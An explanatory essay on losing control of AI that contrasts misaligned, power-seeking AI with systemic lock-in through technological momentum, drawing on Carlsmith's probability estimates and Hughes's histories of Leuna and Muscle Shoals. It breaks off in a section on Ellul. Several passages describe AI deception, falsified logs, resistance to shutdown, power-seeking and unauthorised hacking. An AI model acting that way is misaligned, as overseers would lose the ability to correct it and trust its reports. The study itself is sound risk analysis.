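# Loss of control over AI: technological momentum compared with the single misaligned agent

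## Two accounts of how people could lose control of AI

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the prospect that people will become unable to direct AI systems, or the services and institutions that run on them, and will have no practical way to regain control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires developers of the most advanced models to identify and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) covers both sets of rules, but found no definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries that was clear and widely shared enough to act on.

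There are two different accounts of how people could lose control of AI. In the agent-centred account, an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct it. In the systemic account, people could lose control even if every AI system does what its operators ask, because investment, dependence and competition build up around the technology until no one in charge will accept the losses that changing course would bring. AI safety research and AI companies' testing mostly follow the agent-centred account. The systemic account draws more on the work of historians and philosophers of technology, many of whom were writing about power stations and factories.

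### What control means

Many definitions of control decide between the two accounts in advance, so a fair comparison needs one that does not. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. Under that definition, a company that steers its AI perfectly has not lost control, even if it could not survive a week without it.

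*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's goals instead. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success through luck doesn't count, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. The paper also argues that control belongs to somebody in particular and exists at a particular level. For example, a delivery company controls whether its parcels arrive on time, while the driver controls how the truck gets there.

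They list four requirements. An electricity control room, where staff match supply to demand from moment to moment, offers an example of each:

1. People must be able to set goals and replace them. The staff aim to supply every district, and when a storm brings down the lines they switch to keeping the hospitals lit.
2. They need a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Meters show the grid's frequency falling, an engineer decides to call on reserves, and a power station raises its output.
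3. They need enough capacity to respond to whatever happens, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. The room must have enough reserve on call to cover the sudden failure of its largest power station.
4. The goals of the subsystems must fit the goals of the whole. Power-station owners have to want to generate when the grid is short, and not hold back to push up the price.

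Any of these can fail without a hostile machine. Chin and colleagues separate the capacity a system has from the capacity it will actually use, so a reserve plant adds nothing to usable capacity if the rules forbid anyone to start it. AI can reduce human capacity by letting skills decay, and it can multiply the disturbances people have to deal with, as when fake evidence overwhelms a court. In both cases, people lose control without the AI gaining it.

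The definition is so broad that, according to its proponents, loss of control has existed for a long time. Their examples range from autonomous weapons to an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. They leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to be settled case by case. A regulator would need a further measure to distinguish cases like the chatbot from catastrophes. One scale that Uuk and colleagues describe grades scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how much) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt).

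A broad definition of control is still useful here because it covers cases that a narrower one misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by a large international group of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it. The staff of a power grid's control room might be able to switch off the dispatch software, which decides which power stations run, at any time, and still lose control of the grid because nobody left could balance the network without the software.

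### Active and passive loss

The same 2025 report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people let AI systems make important decisions in ways too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. Most research concerns active loss that nobody designed the systems to cause, and passive scenarios have had, in the report's words, "particularly limited study".

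The 2025 edition described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". The new phrase covers people who could regain control but are unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices, which is the situation that the systemic account describes. Yet the section containing the phrase deals only with active loss. Passive loss is mentioned in a footnote, which points to a separate chapter on human autonomy.

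That chapter cites some early evidence. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after they began working with it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both findings concern individuals and are far from showing that a whole society could become unable to change direction. The report describes these larger effects as highly speculative.

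The labels "active" and "passive" describe how the AI behaves, so they do not correspond exactly to the two accounts, which explain why people cannot recover control. An AI system might actively resist shutdown but stay in service only because its owner fears a competitor, which is a systemic cause. The 2026 report partly allows for such cases. In addition to a system's capabilities and its propensity to misuse them, it considers the deployment environment, which includes how critical the setting is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Economic incentives and the hope of an early lead shape that environment.

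### The agent-centred account, step by step

The agent-centred account is a chain that starts with a capable system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) requires this system to have three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it models the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

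Next, the system has goals that nobody intended. This can happen when the training signal is a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which human raters working under time pressure trained a system to summarise texts, and it learned to produce false but increasingly convincing summaries, some with invented quotations. It can also happen when the signal is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old spot instead.

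In the third step, an odd goal becomes dangerous. Power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Some mathematical models imply that, for sufficiently capable goal-directed systems, most ways of generalising from training would lead to power-seeking. But some of the key models assume that every way of generalising is equally likely, which is false. They also rely on the notion of an AI's "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose AI models.

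An AI system that seeks power needs resources to gain it. Carlsmith considers computing power to run more copies of the system, money, other people's machines, and hired or deceived human labour. He notes that an AI could take over automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that needs human hands. He also stresses that a system seeking power is far from certain to get it, since monitoring, rival systems and AI-assisted defences would all stand in the way.

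In the last step, people fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith expects early incidents to prompt recalls, laws and perhaps treaties, and he thinks these might well be enough. They might not be if capabilities grow faster than people can learn from accidents, or if a system behaves well until open power-seeking is worth the risk. Careful developers might also fall behind careless ones, because safety measures are expensive and reduce performance. An industrial accident such as nuclear contamination can be hard to clean up, but in this scenario the AI also works against people's efforts to correct it.

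Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. *AI Probability Trees* lists all six numbers. The last column shows their running product.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
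| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

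Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent. The product is proportional to each probability, so doubling only the third, from 40 to 80 percent, would raise it to just over 10 percent. Carlsmith made this estimate in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10 percent, and he no longer fully endorses the individual numbers.

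Carlsmith also acknowledged problems with multiplying the premises' probabilities. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* makes a similar criticism, that the report estimates how likely people are to reach a catastrophe when it could have estimated how likely they are to reach a state where catastrophe is very improbable. Carlsmith also worried that his estimate might be too high, because the story is "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it.

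Uuk and colleagues assessed the experimental evidence for the agent-centred account by rating 19 studies of eight properties it relies on, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully, and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade for its quality and not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, while two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. The balance was slightly negative for situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, partly because Uuk and colleagues doubted whether the experiments could tell self-knowledge from memorised facts. This rating seems at odds with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now regularly recognise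 test prompts as tests.

Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, and it quickly became dated. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gardels wrote in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that experts had not expected to see this for decades, if ever.

### The systemic account

In the systemic account, people can lose control even if no AI has an unintended goal. The account concerns large technical systems, which include machines and the firms, laws, skills and users that make them work. Suppose an electricity company hands dispatch to AI software that does the job well. The company stops training engineers to do it by hand, its rivals follow to match its prices, factories plan around the cheaper power, and lenders count on the savings. Each decision is sensible, and the software works as instructed throughout.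 Ten years later, a government wants the grid run for a different purpose. It can still order the change, but the consequences would be too damaging to accept. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way such systems become harder to redirect over time. Jacques Ellul wrote more broadly about "technique", all the methods that people choose for their efficiency, and Langdon Winner about how people change their goals to fit the available means. The recent hypothesis of gradual disempowerment extends the worry to the economy, culture and the state. Of the four requirements, people first lose the capacity to respond, once nobody can run the service manually. They lose the ability to set new goals along with it, though they may not notice until they try.

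### Two questions that tell them apart

Two counterfactual questions help to sort actual cases:

(a) Had the AI done exactly what its operators asked, would they still have lost control?

(b) Without rivals, sunk investment or dependent users, would those in charge have stopped or corrected it?

In the grid example, suppose the dispatch software falsifies its logs so that engineers will leave it running, and they find out, switch it off and go back to manual work the same afternoon. This failure is agent-centred, because an obedient system would have caused no trouble and nothing prevented the engineers from correcting it. Now suppose the software has never disobeyed, but when the government wants a change, the company replies that it will need five years because nobody else can do the work. The answer to both questions is yes, and the case is systemic. A third case is mixed. The software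 falsifies its logs and everybody knows, but the company keeps it on because the hospitals need power tonight. The answer to (a) is no and the answer to (b) is yes, so the agent-centred account explains the falsified logs and the systemic account explains why the software stays on.

Russell's position, as Gardels reports it, combines the two accounts. He fears systems capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not these match what people want, which is the agent-centred account. But he attributes companies' decision to carry on regardless to competition. A chief executive who held back the next model until the control problem was solved would lose the company's investors and then the job. Russell says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

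In question (a), "asked" has to mean what the operators intended, including the limits they took for granted. A system that follows the letter of a badly written instruction has, in one sense, obeyed. If that counted as doing what was asked, much of the agent-centred account would become systemic by definition, since poorly specified goals are one of the main causes of trouble in that account. The answer also depends on whose request is meant, because a model can follow its developer's wishes by refusing its user's request.

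Even if AIs obeyed perfectly, a lot would be left unsolved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes making current AIs follow instructions as a tame technical problem, with clear criteria for success. It calls steering a population of fast-changing AIs a wicked problem, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Question (a) is about the difficulties that would remain if the tame problem were solved.

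Question (b) is harder to answer because nobody can observe a company without its competitors. Answering yes does not show that those in charge behaved badly. For example, if the users who depend on a system include patients on ventilators, there is an excellent reason not to cut the power. If the answer is no, that does not necessarily mean an AI went rogue, because the people in charge may never have noticed a problem or may have liked things as they were.

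### What each account predicts

If the accounts differ in substance, they should lead people to expect different things before and after control slips.

| | Agent-centred account | Systemic account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Deception, resistance to shutdown, unauthorised access or copying | Fading skills, untested manual fallback, contracts without an exit, rising cost of switching |
| Speed | Possibly hours or days once the system acts, perhaps after a long period of good behaviour | Years of build-up, though the crisis that exposes it may be sudden |
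| Who notices | Developers, outside evaluators, security teams | Operators, auditors and customers, often only when someone tries to withdraw |
| What reverses the loss | Shutting down, containing or retraining the system | Rebuilding skills and alternatives, and agreement among rivals; shutdown alone may make things worse |

Researchers have studied the agent-centred warning signs far more than the systemic ones. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) sorts the agent-centred signs into motives, capabilities and behaviours that weaken outside control, and divides these into 13 aspects. The aspects are meant to be read together, because an alarming result in a single test may be an isolated failure. A comparable checklist for the systemic account would cover staff rosters, contracts and emergency drills, and very little of it would require access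 to a model.

Speed is the least helpful row in the comparison, because how quickly people lost control would not show which account applied. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts an open, quick takeover with threats that accumulate until a trigger point, but those threats also move fast once they reach that point. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile and gradual loss to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American stock indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. The crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading behind it had taken years. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities.

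Chin puts most safeguards against sudden loss upstream, in decisions about whether to continue developing a model. He puts those against gradual loss mostly downstream, in how society adopts the technology, because the hazard there is generally capable AI, which is what people want. One can distinguish the two kinds of loss in practice by what happens after people switch the AI system off. If the service resumes under human management and the trouble ends, the system was the obstacle to regaining control. If people can switch it off but cannot cope with the consequences, the obstacle is everything they have built around it.

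## German synthetic fuel, Muscle Shoals and the idea of technological momentum

The systemic account takes one of its main concepts from Thomas Hughes, an American who trained as an engineer and then as a historian of European diplomacy. Tributes in *Thomas P. Hughes*, published by the Society for the History of Technology, credit him with defining much of his field's vocabulary. He introduced the term "technological momentum" in a 1969 article about a German chemical company and kept revising the idea until 1994. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) traces it through each version.

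Hughes wanted to know why the company, IG Farben, agreed within a year of Hitler becoming chancellor to make petrol from coal for the Nazi government. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later based a conspiracy charge against Farben's managers on this agreement, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes thought historians had overlooked what the company had built and learned over the previous twenty years, though he was not trying to refute the charge.

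### From ammonia to petrol

Germany had plenty of coal and almost no oil. Its path to making oil from coal began with the manufacture of ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser and explosives. The chemist Fritz Haber had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and between 1909 and 1913 Carl Bosch of the chemical firm BASF turned Haber's laboratory process into an industry. Stranges (1984) reports in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* that BASF's chemists tested 2,500 substances in about 6,500 experiments to find a cheap catalyst. Hydrogen made ordinary steel brittle, so Bosch's engineers designed a double-walled reaction vessel that let leaking gas escape harmlessly through small holes. BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau on 9 September 1913 and completed a second at Leuna in April 1917. By the end of the First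 World War, the two plants could make 620 tonnes of ammonia a day.

After the war, BASF had enormous high-pressure plants and hundreds of people who knew how to use them, and these people looked for other things to make. In 1923 the company began producing methanol at Leuna from carbon monoxide and hydrogen, using much of what it had learned from ammonia. It then turned to coal. Friedrich Bergius had already shown that coal would react with hydrogen under pressure to form oil, a process called hydrogenation. But he had not studied catalysts, and because he did everything in one step, he got relatively little petrol, of poor quality. BASF's scientists corrected both faults in 1925 and 1926, as the firm was becoming part of IG Farben. In June 1926 Bosch decided to build a large petrol plant at Leuna.

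The Leuna plant worked but was unprofitable. By late 1929 it was making petrol at a rate of 70,000 tonnes a year, which disappointed Farben's executives, and by 1931 the rate had reached 100,000. Meanwhile, the Depression ruined the market. The German government helped in April 1930 by raising the duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 reichsmarks a tonne, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*, a book on synthetic fuels. The book concludes that the industry might still have collapsed without its special relationship with the Nazi government.

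That relationship began before the Nazis took power. Nazi newspapers had been attacking the synthetic petrol programme, so in 1932 two Farben managers, Heinrich Bütefisch and Heinrich Gattineau, went to see Hitler. The Nuremberg trial record, published by the Mazal Library, shows that Hitler promised to stop the attacks and support the programme. Farben began a large expansion of Leuna in the spring of 1933. On 14 December it signed an agreement with the economics ministry that guaranteed the price and volume of its sales, and in return it agreed to raise Leuna's output to 350,000 tonnes a year. The website German History in Documents and Images (GHDI) describes the fuel as "otherwise uncompetitive".

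The agreement benefited both sides. Bütefisch testified that Leuna's profits eventually exceeded the guaranteed level by 91 million reichsmarks, which Farben owed to the state. Synthetic fuels met about half of Germany's petroleum needs between 1940 and 1944.

Hughes concluded that hydrogenation had "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it" and so contributed to the company's decision to work with the Nazis. In 1969 he described this momentum as a drive to produce and a drive to create. The managers wanted to keep an expensive plant running, and the chemists wanted to go on solving the kind of problem they were good at.

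This explains why Farben needed a buyer, but not why the state became one. The new government wanted fuel for rearmament and jobs for the unemployed. One Farben witness recalled telling Gottfried Feder, a state secretary trying to find work for the unemployed, that the company could not afford to make more than 100,000 tonnes a year at Leuna. A profit-seeking firm with no attachment to hydrogenation might also have accepted a guaranteed price. To isolate the effect of momentum, we would need to compare Farben with firms that had no such plants but faced the same government. Germany's lignite producers offer a partial comparison, since the government had to compel them in 1934 to finance a new synthetic fuel company.

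The Leuna case fits the systemic account because it involved no misaligned machine. But it is a mild example of losing control, since Farben's managers could still have closed the plant in 1932. They would have had to write off most of what the company had spent on it and break up a team that had taken twenty years to assemble, so they chose to look for help instead.

### Muscle Shoals after the armistice

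Hughes's other case began with the same wartime need for explosives. President Woodrow Wilson authorised a dam on the Tennessee River, near Muscle Shoals in Alabama, to help power factories making nitrates. According to the University of Houston's *Muscle Shoals*, 18,000 workers came to build them. The factories produced their first nitrates two weeks after the armistice of November 1918. By then the United States no longer needed them for the war, and its dam was only half built.

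For the next fifteen years, politicians and businessmen argued about what to do with the nitrate works and the unfinished dam. Scientific American's *America's Greatest Dam* (May 1921) warned that Congress was about to halt the project to save money. Henry Ford offered $5 million for the works and the dam, which Congress considered far too little. In 1922 he proposed a city 75 miles long beside the river, with factories and farms side by side and more dams upstream. Land dealers bought up the surrounding country and divided it into lots 25 feet wide. Congress turned Ford down again, and the government finished the dam itself in 1924.

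Senator George Norris of Nebraska wanted the government to run the site for the public. Congress passed bills to do this in 1928 and 1931, but Presidents Calvin Coolidge and Herbert Hoover blocked them. In 1933, under Franklin Roosevelt, Congress finally created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that sold the dam's electricity, built many more dams and used the old nitrate works to develop fertiliser.

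Hughes wrote in 1994 that the dam had acted "like a magnetic field, attracting plans and projects suited to its characteristics". This is partly right. Nearly everyone who wanted Muscle Shoals wanted it for cheap electricity or fertiliser, because the equipment could provide them. But the dam had much less influence over who would own it or whom it would serve. Ford's private city and Norris's public authority would have used the same turbines for very different ends, and the choice between them depended on votes in Congress and the result of a presidential election.

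The two cases therefore show momentum of different strengths. The managers of the company that owned Leuna had staked money and reputations on it, and they found a buyer. At Muscle Shoals, no comparable organisation depended on the site for its survival. The structures remained, but for years nobody could agree on how to use them.

### How momentum builds

Shields recounts that by 1994 Hughes had identified four sources of momentum: acquired skill and knowledge, special-purpose machines, large physical structures, and organisations. Outside groups that depend on the system are a fifth source.

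Technological momentum usually starts with skills. People who have spent years learning to solve one kind of problem look for more like it, as BASF's chemists did after 1918. Hughes also cited American railway engineers, who applied what they knew to transport within cities.

Special-purpose machinery makes those skills more valuable and the alternatives less attractive. A vessel built to hold hydrogen at 200 atmospheres is valuable to a company that makes ammonia or petrol from coal, but worth little more than its scrap value to anyone else, so its owner may accept a poor return to avoid a large loss. Large structures add to the problem because they take years to build and can last for generations. The need for American nitrates disappeared in November 1918, when the dam was only half finished.

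Organisations then grow up around the equipment, with departments that have budgets, managers who have careers to protect, and established ideas about what counts as a good proposal. The inventor Elmer Sperry, whose biography Hughes wrote, rarely found a manufacturer willing to abandon a product in which it had invested heavily, so he often had to start a new company for each invention. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes described a friend who was encouraged to leave by the large corporation he worked for, which paid for him to set up his own workshop. Its managers knew that the organisation would stifle his more radical ideas.

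Finally, people outside the organisation make commitments that depend on the system. Banks lend against it, universities train students for it, and suppliers build factories to serve it. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Momentum*, uses the example of the car in the United States. Once most families had cars, developers built suburbs that nobody could reach without one, and cities dismantled their public transport, so families who would rather take the tram no longer can. At this stage the people who run the system could not easily redirect it even if they wanted to, because so many others would be worse off.

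Each step makes the next more likely, and nobody has to intend the overall result. Skilled staff design specialised machines, which need a permanent organisation to run them, and that organisation attracts lenders and customers.

### Young systems and mature ones

In *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electricity supply, Hughes extended the idea of momentum from a technology such as hydrogenation to a whole large technical system, including its firms, laws and users. This led to his best-known claim, that society has the most influence over such systems when they are young, while mature systems have more influence over society.

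London shows how much influence a society can have on a technology early on. From 1882, Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity companies within local government boundaries, some of them medieval. Parishes and counties could not regulate or buy up a company whose cables ran into the next district, so they preferred small ones. Hughes (1991) reports in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that early in the twentieth century Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, with ten frequencies and 24 voltages for distribution. A Londoner might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, work in an office and read at home. Chicago had a single system with several large power stations and much lower costs. British engineers were just as good, and they complained bitterly about the law.

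*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* reports Hughes's view that this locally controlled patchwork held back London's industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly. The comparison also complicates the claim about age, since the two cities had been building electricity supplies for about equally long. They differed in how far companies had been able to grow and merge.

Hughes illustrated the mature stage with the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), a holding company that controlled many American utilities in the 1920s. At first it had to adapt to its surroundings, but it increasingly shaped them as it gained engineers, power stations and financial connections. Hughes thought that by then only a historic event on the scale of the Great Depression could break or deflect its power.

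He presented momentum as a middle position between technological determinism and social construction. Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, while social construction holds that social groups decide what a technology becomes. He argued that social construction better explains young systems and determinism better explains mature ones. But he did not say how to tell when a system has passed from one stage to the other, which is what anyone trying to keep control of a technology most needs to know.

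### Lock-in among users

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model that gives an exact turning point for technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. A telephone network is one example, since each new subscriber is another person to call.

Suppose that there are two technologies, A and B, and two groups of users. Let n(A) and n(B) be the number of other people who already use each one. Users value them as follows:

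| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 + n(A) | 8 + n(B) |
| Group 2 | 8 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

Group 1 naturally prefers A, and group 2 prefers B. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment. At first, everyone follows their natural preference.

Now suppose that, by chance, the first three users all come from group 1 and choose A. The fourth comes from group 2. For this person, A is worth 8 + 3 = 11 and B is worth 10 + 0 = 10, so they choose A as well. The next member of group 2 compares 12 with 10, and the gap keeps growing. In general, group 2 prefers A when

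8 + n(A) > 10 + n(B), or n(A) − n(B) > 2.

Once either A or B leads by more than two users, both groups choose the leader from then on.

If each new user is equally likely to come from either group, and people who are indifferent follow their natural preference, the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each user until it reaches three in either direction. This takes nine users on average. There is a one in four chance that it takes only three, because the first three users have a one in eight chance of all coming from group 1 and the same chance of all coming from group 2. A and B are equally likely to win, and the winner can't be predicted from the technologies themselves.

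The outcome can also be worse for users than the alternative. Suppose the early users have left and 100 members of group 2 all use A. Each gets 8 + 99 = 107. If they all moved to B together, each would get 10 + 99 = 109, but anyone who moved alone would get only 10. This is lock-in, where nobody has a reason to switch first even though everybody would gain from switching together.

In the same model, a government that wants the next member of group 2 to choose B must offer a subsidy of more than A's lead minus 2. This is just over 1 when A leads by three users, and just over 48 when it leads by 50. Intervening early costs very little, but few people can see a need for it at that point.

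The conclusion holds only if the benefit of having more users eventually outweighs people's natural preferences. If the benefit stopped growing after the first user, A could never be worth more than 9 to group 2, who would keep choosing B because it is worth 10 to them. Lock-in is also less likely if users can coordinate, or if engineers can make the two technologies work together.

At Leuna, the pressure to continue came from the producer, which had plants and staff it didn't want to lose. Arthur's model, in which lock-in works through users, doesn't explain this. Petrol made from coal burned in the same engines as petrol made from oil, so drivers gained nothing when other drivers bought it. Momentum in Hughes's sense can work through suppliers alone. An AI system embedded in a public service could be hard to remove for both reasons, and the remedies would differ. Users might need a coordinated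 move to something else, while a supplier might need another use for its staff and data centres, or compensation for closing them.

### What can break momentum

Early readers understandably took Hughes for a determinist. In 1974 the historian Eugene Ferguson wrote that, in Hughes's view, technologists are "pushed by the technological momentum of their system". Farben's own history of the Leuna works had used similar language, though people who have made a terrible decision have an obvious reason to describe it as inevitable. An extract in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII* is headed "Mysterious haste — historic compulsion".

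Hughes later rejected this reading. He wrote in 1987 that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", and in the American Heritage interview he dismissed the idea of technology as a juggernaut dragging society behind it. As evidence, he cited the English councils that had delayed electrification for years. The writers Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner took more seriously the possibility that technology could escape its makers' control.

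He gave examples of events that slowed or redirected a mature system. Petrol shortages changed the design of American cars, and political pressure made manufacturers improve mileage and reduce pollution. The accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979 set back nuclear power, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 disrupted the American crewed space programme. Momentum can also fade with no single disaster. Electricity companies in the United States expected to fit nuclear reactors into their usual pattern of growth, but had to deal with changes in the oil supply, environmental campaigners and equipment that was no longer becoming much more efficient.

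Most of these events changed a system's direction without ending it. Americans went on driving, and the shuttle flew again. The events also suggest that people often regain influence over a mature system only after something has gone badly wrong, which is a poor safeguard if the first serious accident could be catastrophic.

The size of a shock does not determine its effect on a technological system. Hughes named the Great Depression as the kind of event that could deflect EBASCO, but in Germany the same slump pushed Farben towards a government that would pay for even more hydrogenation. A shock may break a system's momentum if nobody rescues the organisation in trouble, but it may leave the system more entrenched than before if the organisation finds a powerful enough sponsor.

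### A metaphor without a measure

In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and it determines how much force is needed to stop a moving object within a given time. In 1983 Hughes proposed equivalents for a technical system, with machines and structures as its mass, its rate of growth as its velocity, and its goals as its direction. But he never gave units for any of them, and there is no obvious way to combine things as different as a dam and an engineer's career into a single measure.

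The comparison with physical momentum also fails for one of Hughes's own cases, Muscle Shoals, which hardly grew between the completion of the dam in 1924 and the creation of the TVA. If growth is the equivalent of velocity, the project had almost no momentum during those years, whatever its mass. Hughes was describing something closer to inertia, and elsewhere he used "momentum" and "inertia" almost interchangeably.

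Without a measure of momentum, the explanation can become circular. One can attribute a system's survival in a crisis to high momentum, and its collapse to too little momentum or too big a crisis, so neither outcome tests the theory. Historians have raised doubts of this kind for decades, and Shields cites a 1991 critique in which R. A. Buchanan questioned whether momentum explains anything.

Shields tried to make the idea more exact with a "momentum profile", which describes how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems and with its own past, which goals it is moving towards, and what forces are strengthening or weakening it. For example, he described American air travel in 2007 as having large but fairly constant momentum, with strong passenger demand pushing it forward and rising fuel costs holding it back. The profile helps to organise information, but calling momentum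 "large" is still a judgement. The categories also overlap: Shields counts acquired skills as part of a system's momentum, but the involvement of skilled people as a force acting on it. In physics, momentum and force are different quantities, and a calculation that confused them would give the wrong answer.

The objection is strong against treating momentum as a quantity. It is weaker against the mechanism, because an investigator can observe each part of the mechanism separately. For example, they can find out how much a machine would sell for, or how many customers have another supplier, without calculating total momentum.

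### Evidence to collect before the outcome is known

A useful test of momentum would be to record its sources before anyone tries to change the system, and then check whether those sources predicted how hard the change was.

| Source | What to record | What would suggest high momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Where staff could work if the system closed, and what new projects they propose | Few comparable jobs, and proposals that reuse the same methods for new purposes |
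| Machinery | Resale value as a share of what it cost | Most of the value would disappear in a sale |
| Structures | Remaining working life, compared with how long the original purpose will last | Structures that will long outlive their purpose |
| Organisations | Who can order a halt, and what they would lose by it | The people who decide have the most to lose |
| Dependents | The time and money each would need to switch | Costs that rise from one year to the next |

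The trend matters more than any single figure. Suppose a city estimates every year how much money and time it would take to replace the software that runs its water supply. If the estimate rises from $2 million and three months to $40 million and four years, with no comparable improvement in the service, the city is losing its ability to switch, even if it has never tried to. This resembles the rising subsidy in Arthur's model, and it provides a way to measure at least one part of momentum.

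High switching costs do not show that anyone has lost control. Replacing a city's water pipes would be very expensive, but hardly anyone wants to replace them. Investigators would also need evidence that the people in charge want something different, such as a stated plan to leave the system, a missed deadline or the loss of the system's original purpose. How people respond to that loss is especially informative. The system's momentum was probably low if they wind it down, and high if they look for a new purpose that suits the existing equipment, as BASF did after 1918.

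Anyone looking for momentum would also need to rule out ordinary profit. A company that expands a plant because customers will pay for the product is responding to demand. Momentum is a better explanation when the company puts new money into a product that loses money, or asks the state for protection when it could close the plant at a modest cost. By this test, an observer in Germany could have seen warning signs by 1932, when a lack of money limited Leuna's output, the industry depended on a high import duty, and Farben's managers were seeking Hitler's support.

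But ninety years later, it is easy to pick signs that fit Leuna. A fair test would use systems whose future is still uncertain, some that look entrenched and some that don't, and record predictions before anyone tries to change the systems.

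## Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner on technology that escapes its makers

Hughes thought that people could redirect even a mature technical system after a large enough shock. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, was less hopeful. In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964), he argued that people still ran individual machines but no longer decided where technology as a whole was going. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political scientist Langdon Winner kept much of this argument but tried to explain it through the observable behaviour of people and organisations.

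### Technique and the one best way

Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, for any purpose, that people have worked out by reason and made as efficient as they can. The term covers machines, but also filing systems and ways of training athletes or policing a city.

People have always had techniques, such as striking a flint to make a spark. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that, for Ellul, earlier societies kept techniques within narrow limits. They had few methods for any one task, made little effort to perfect them, and seldom learned what other regions were doing. Custom governed the rest of life. This changed around 1800, when several conditions coincided, including a growing population, a long accumulation of technical experience and the weakening of traditional social groups. Ellul thought they coincided by chance, so he did not think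 technology had been destined to escape human control.

Ellul identified six main traits of modern technique. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay on his book in The New Atlantis, illustrates his thinking with standardised tests in American schools, and the example extends easily to all six traits.

| Trait | What Ellul meant | In school testing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatism | The most efficient method wins without anyone really choosing it | Schools adopt whichever teaching method raises scores most |
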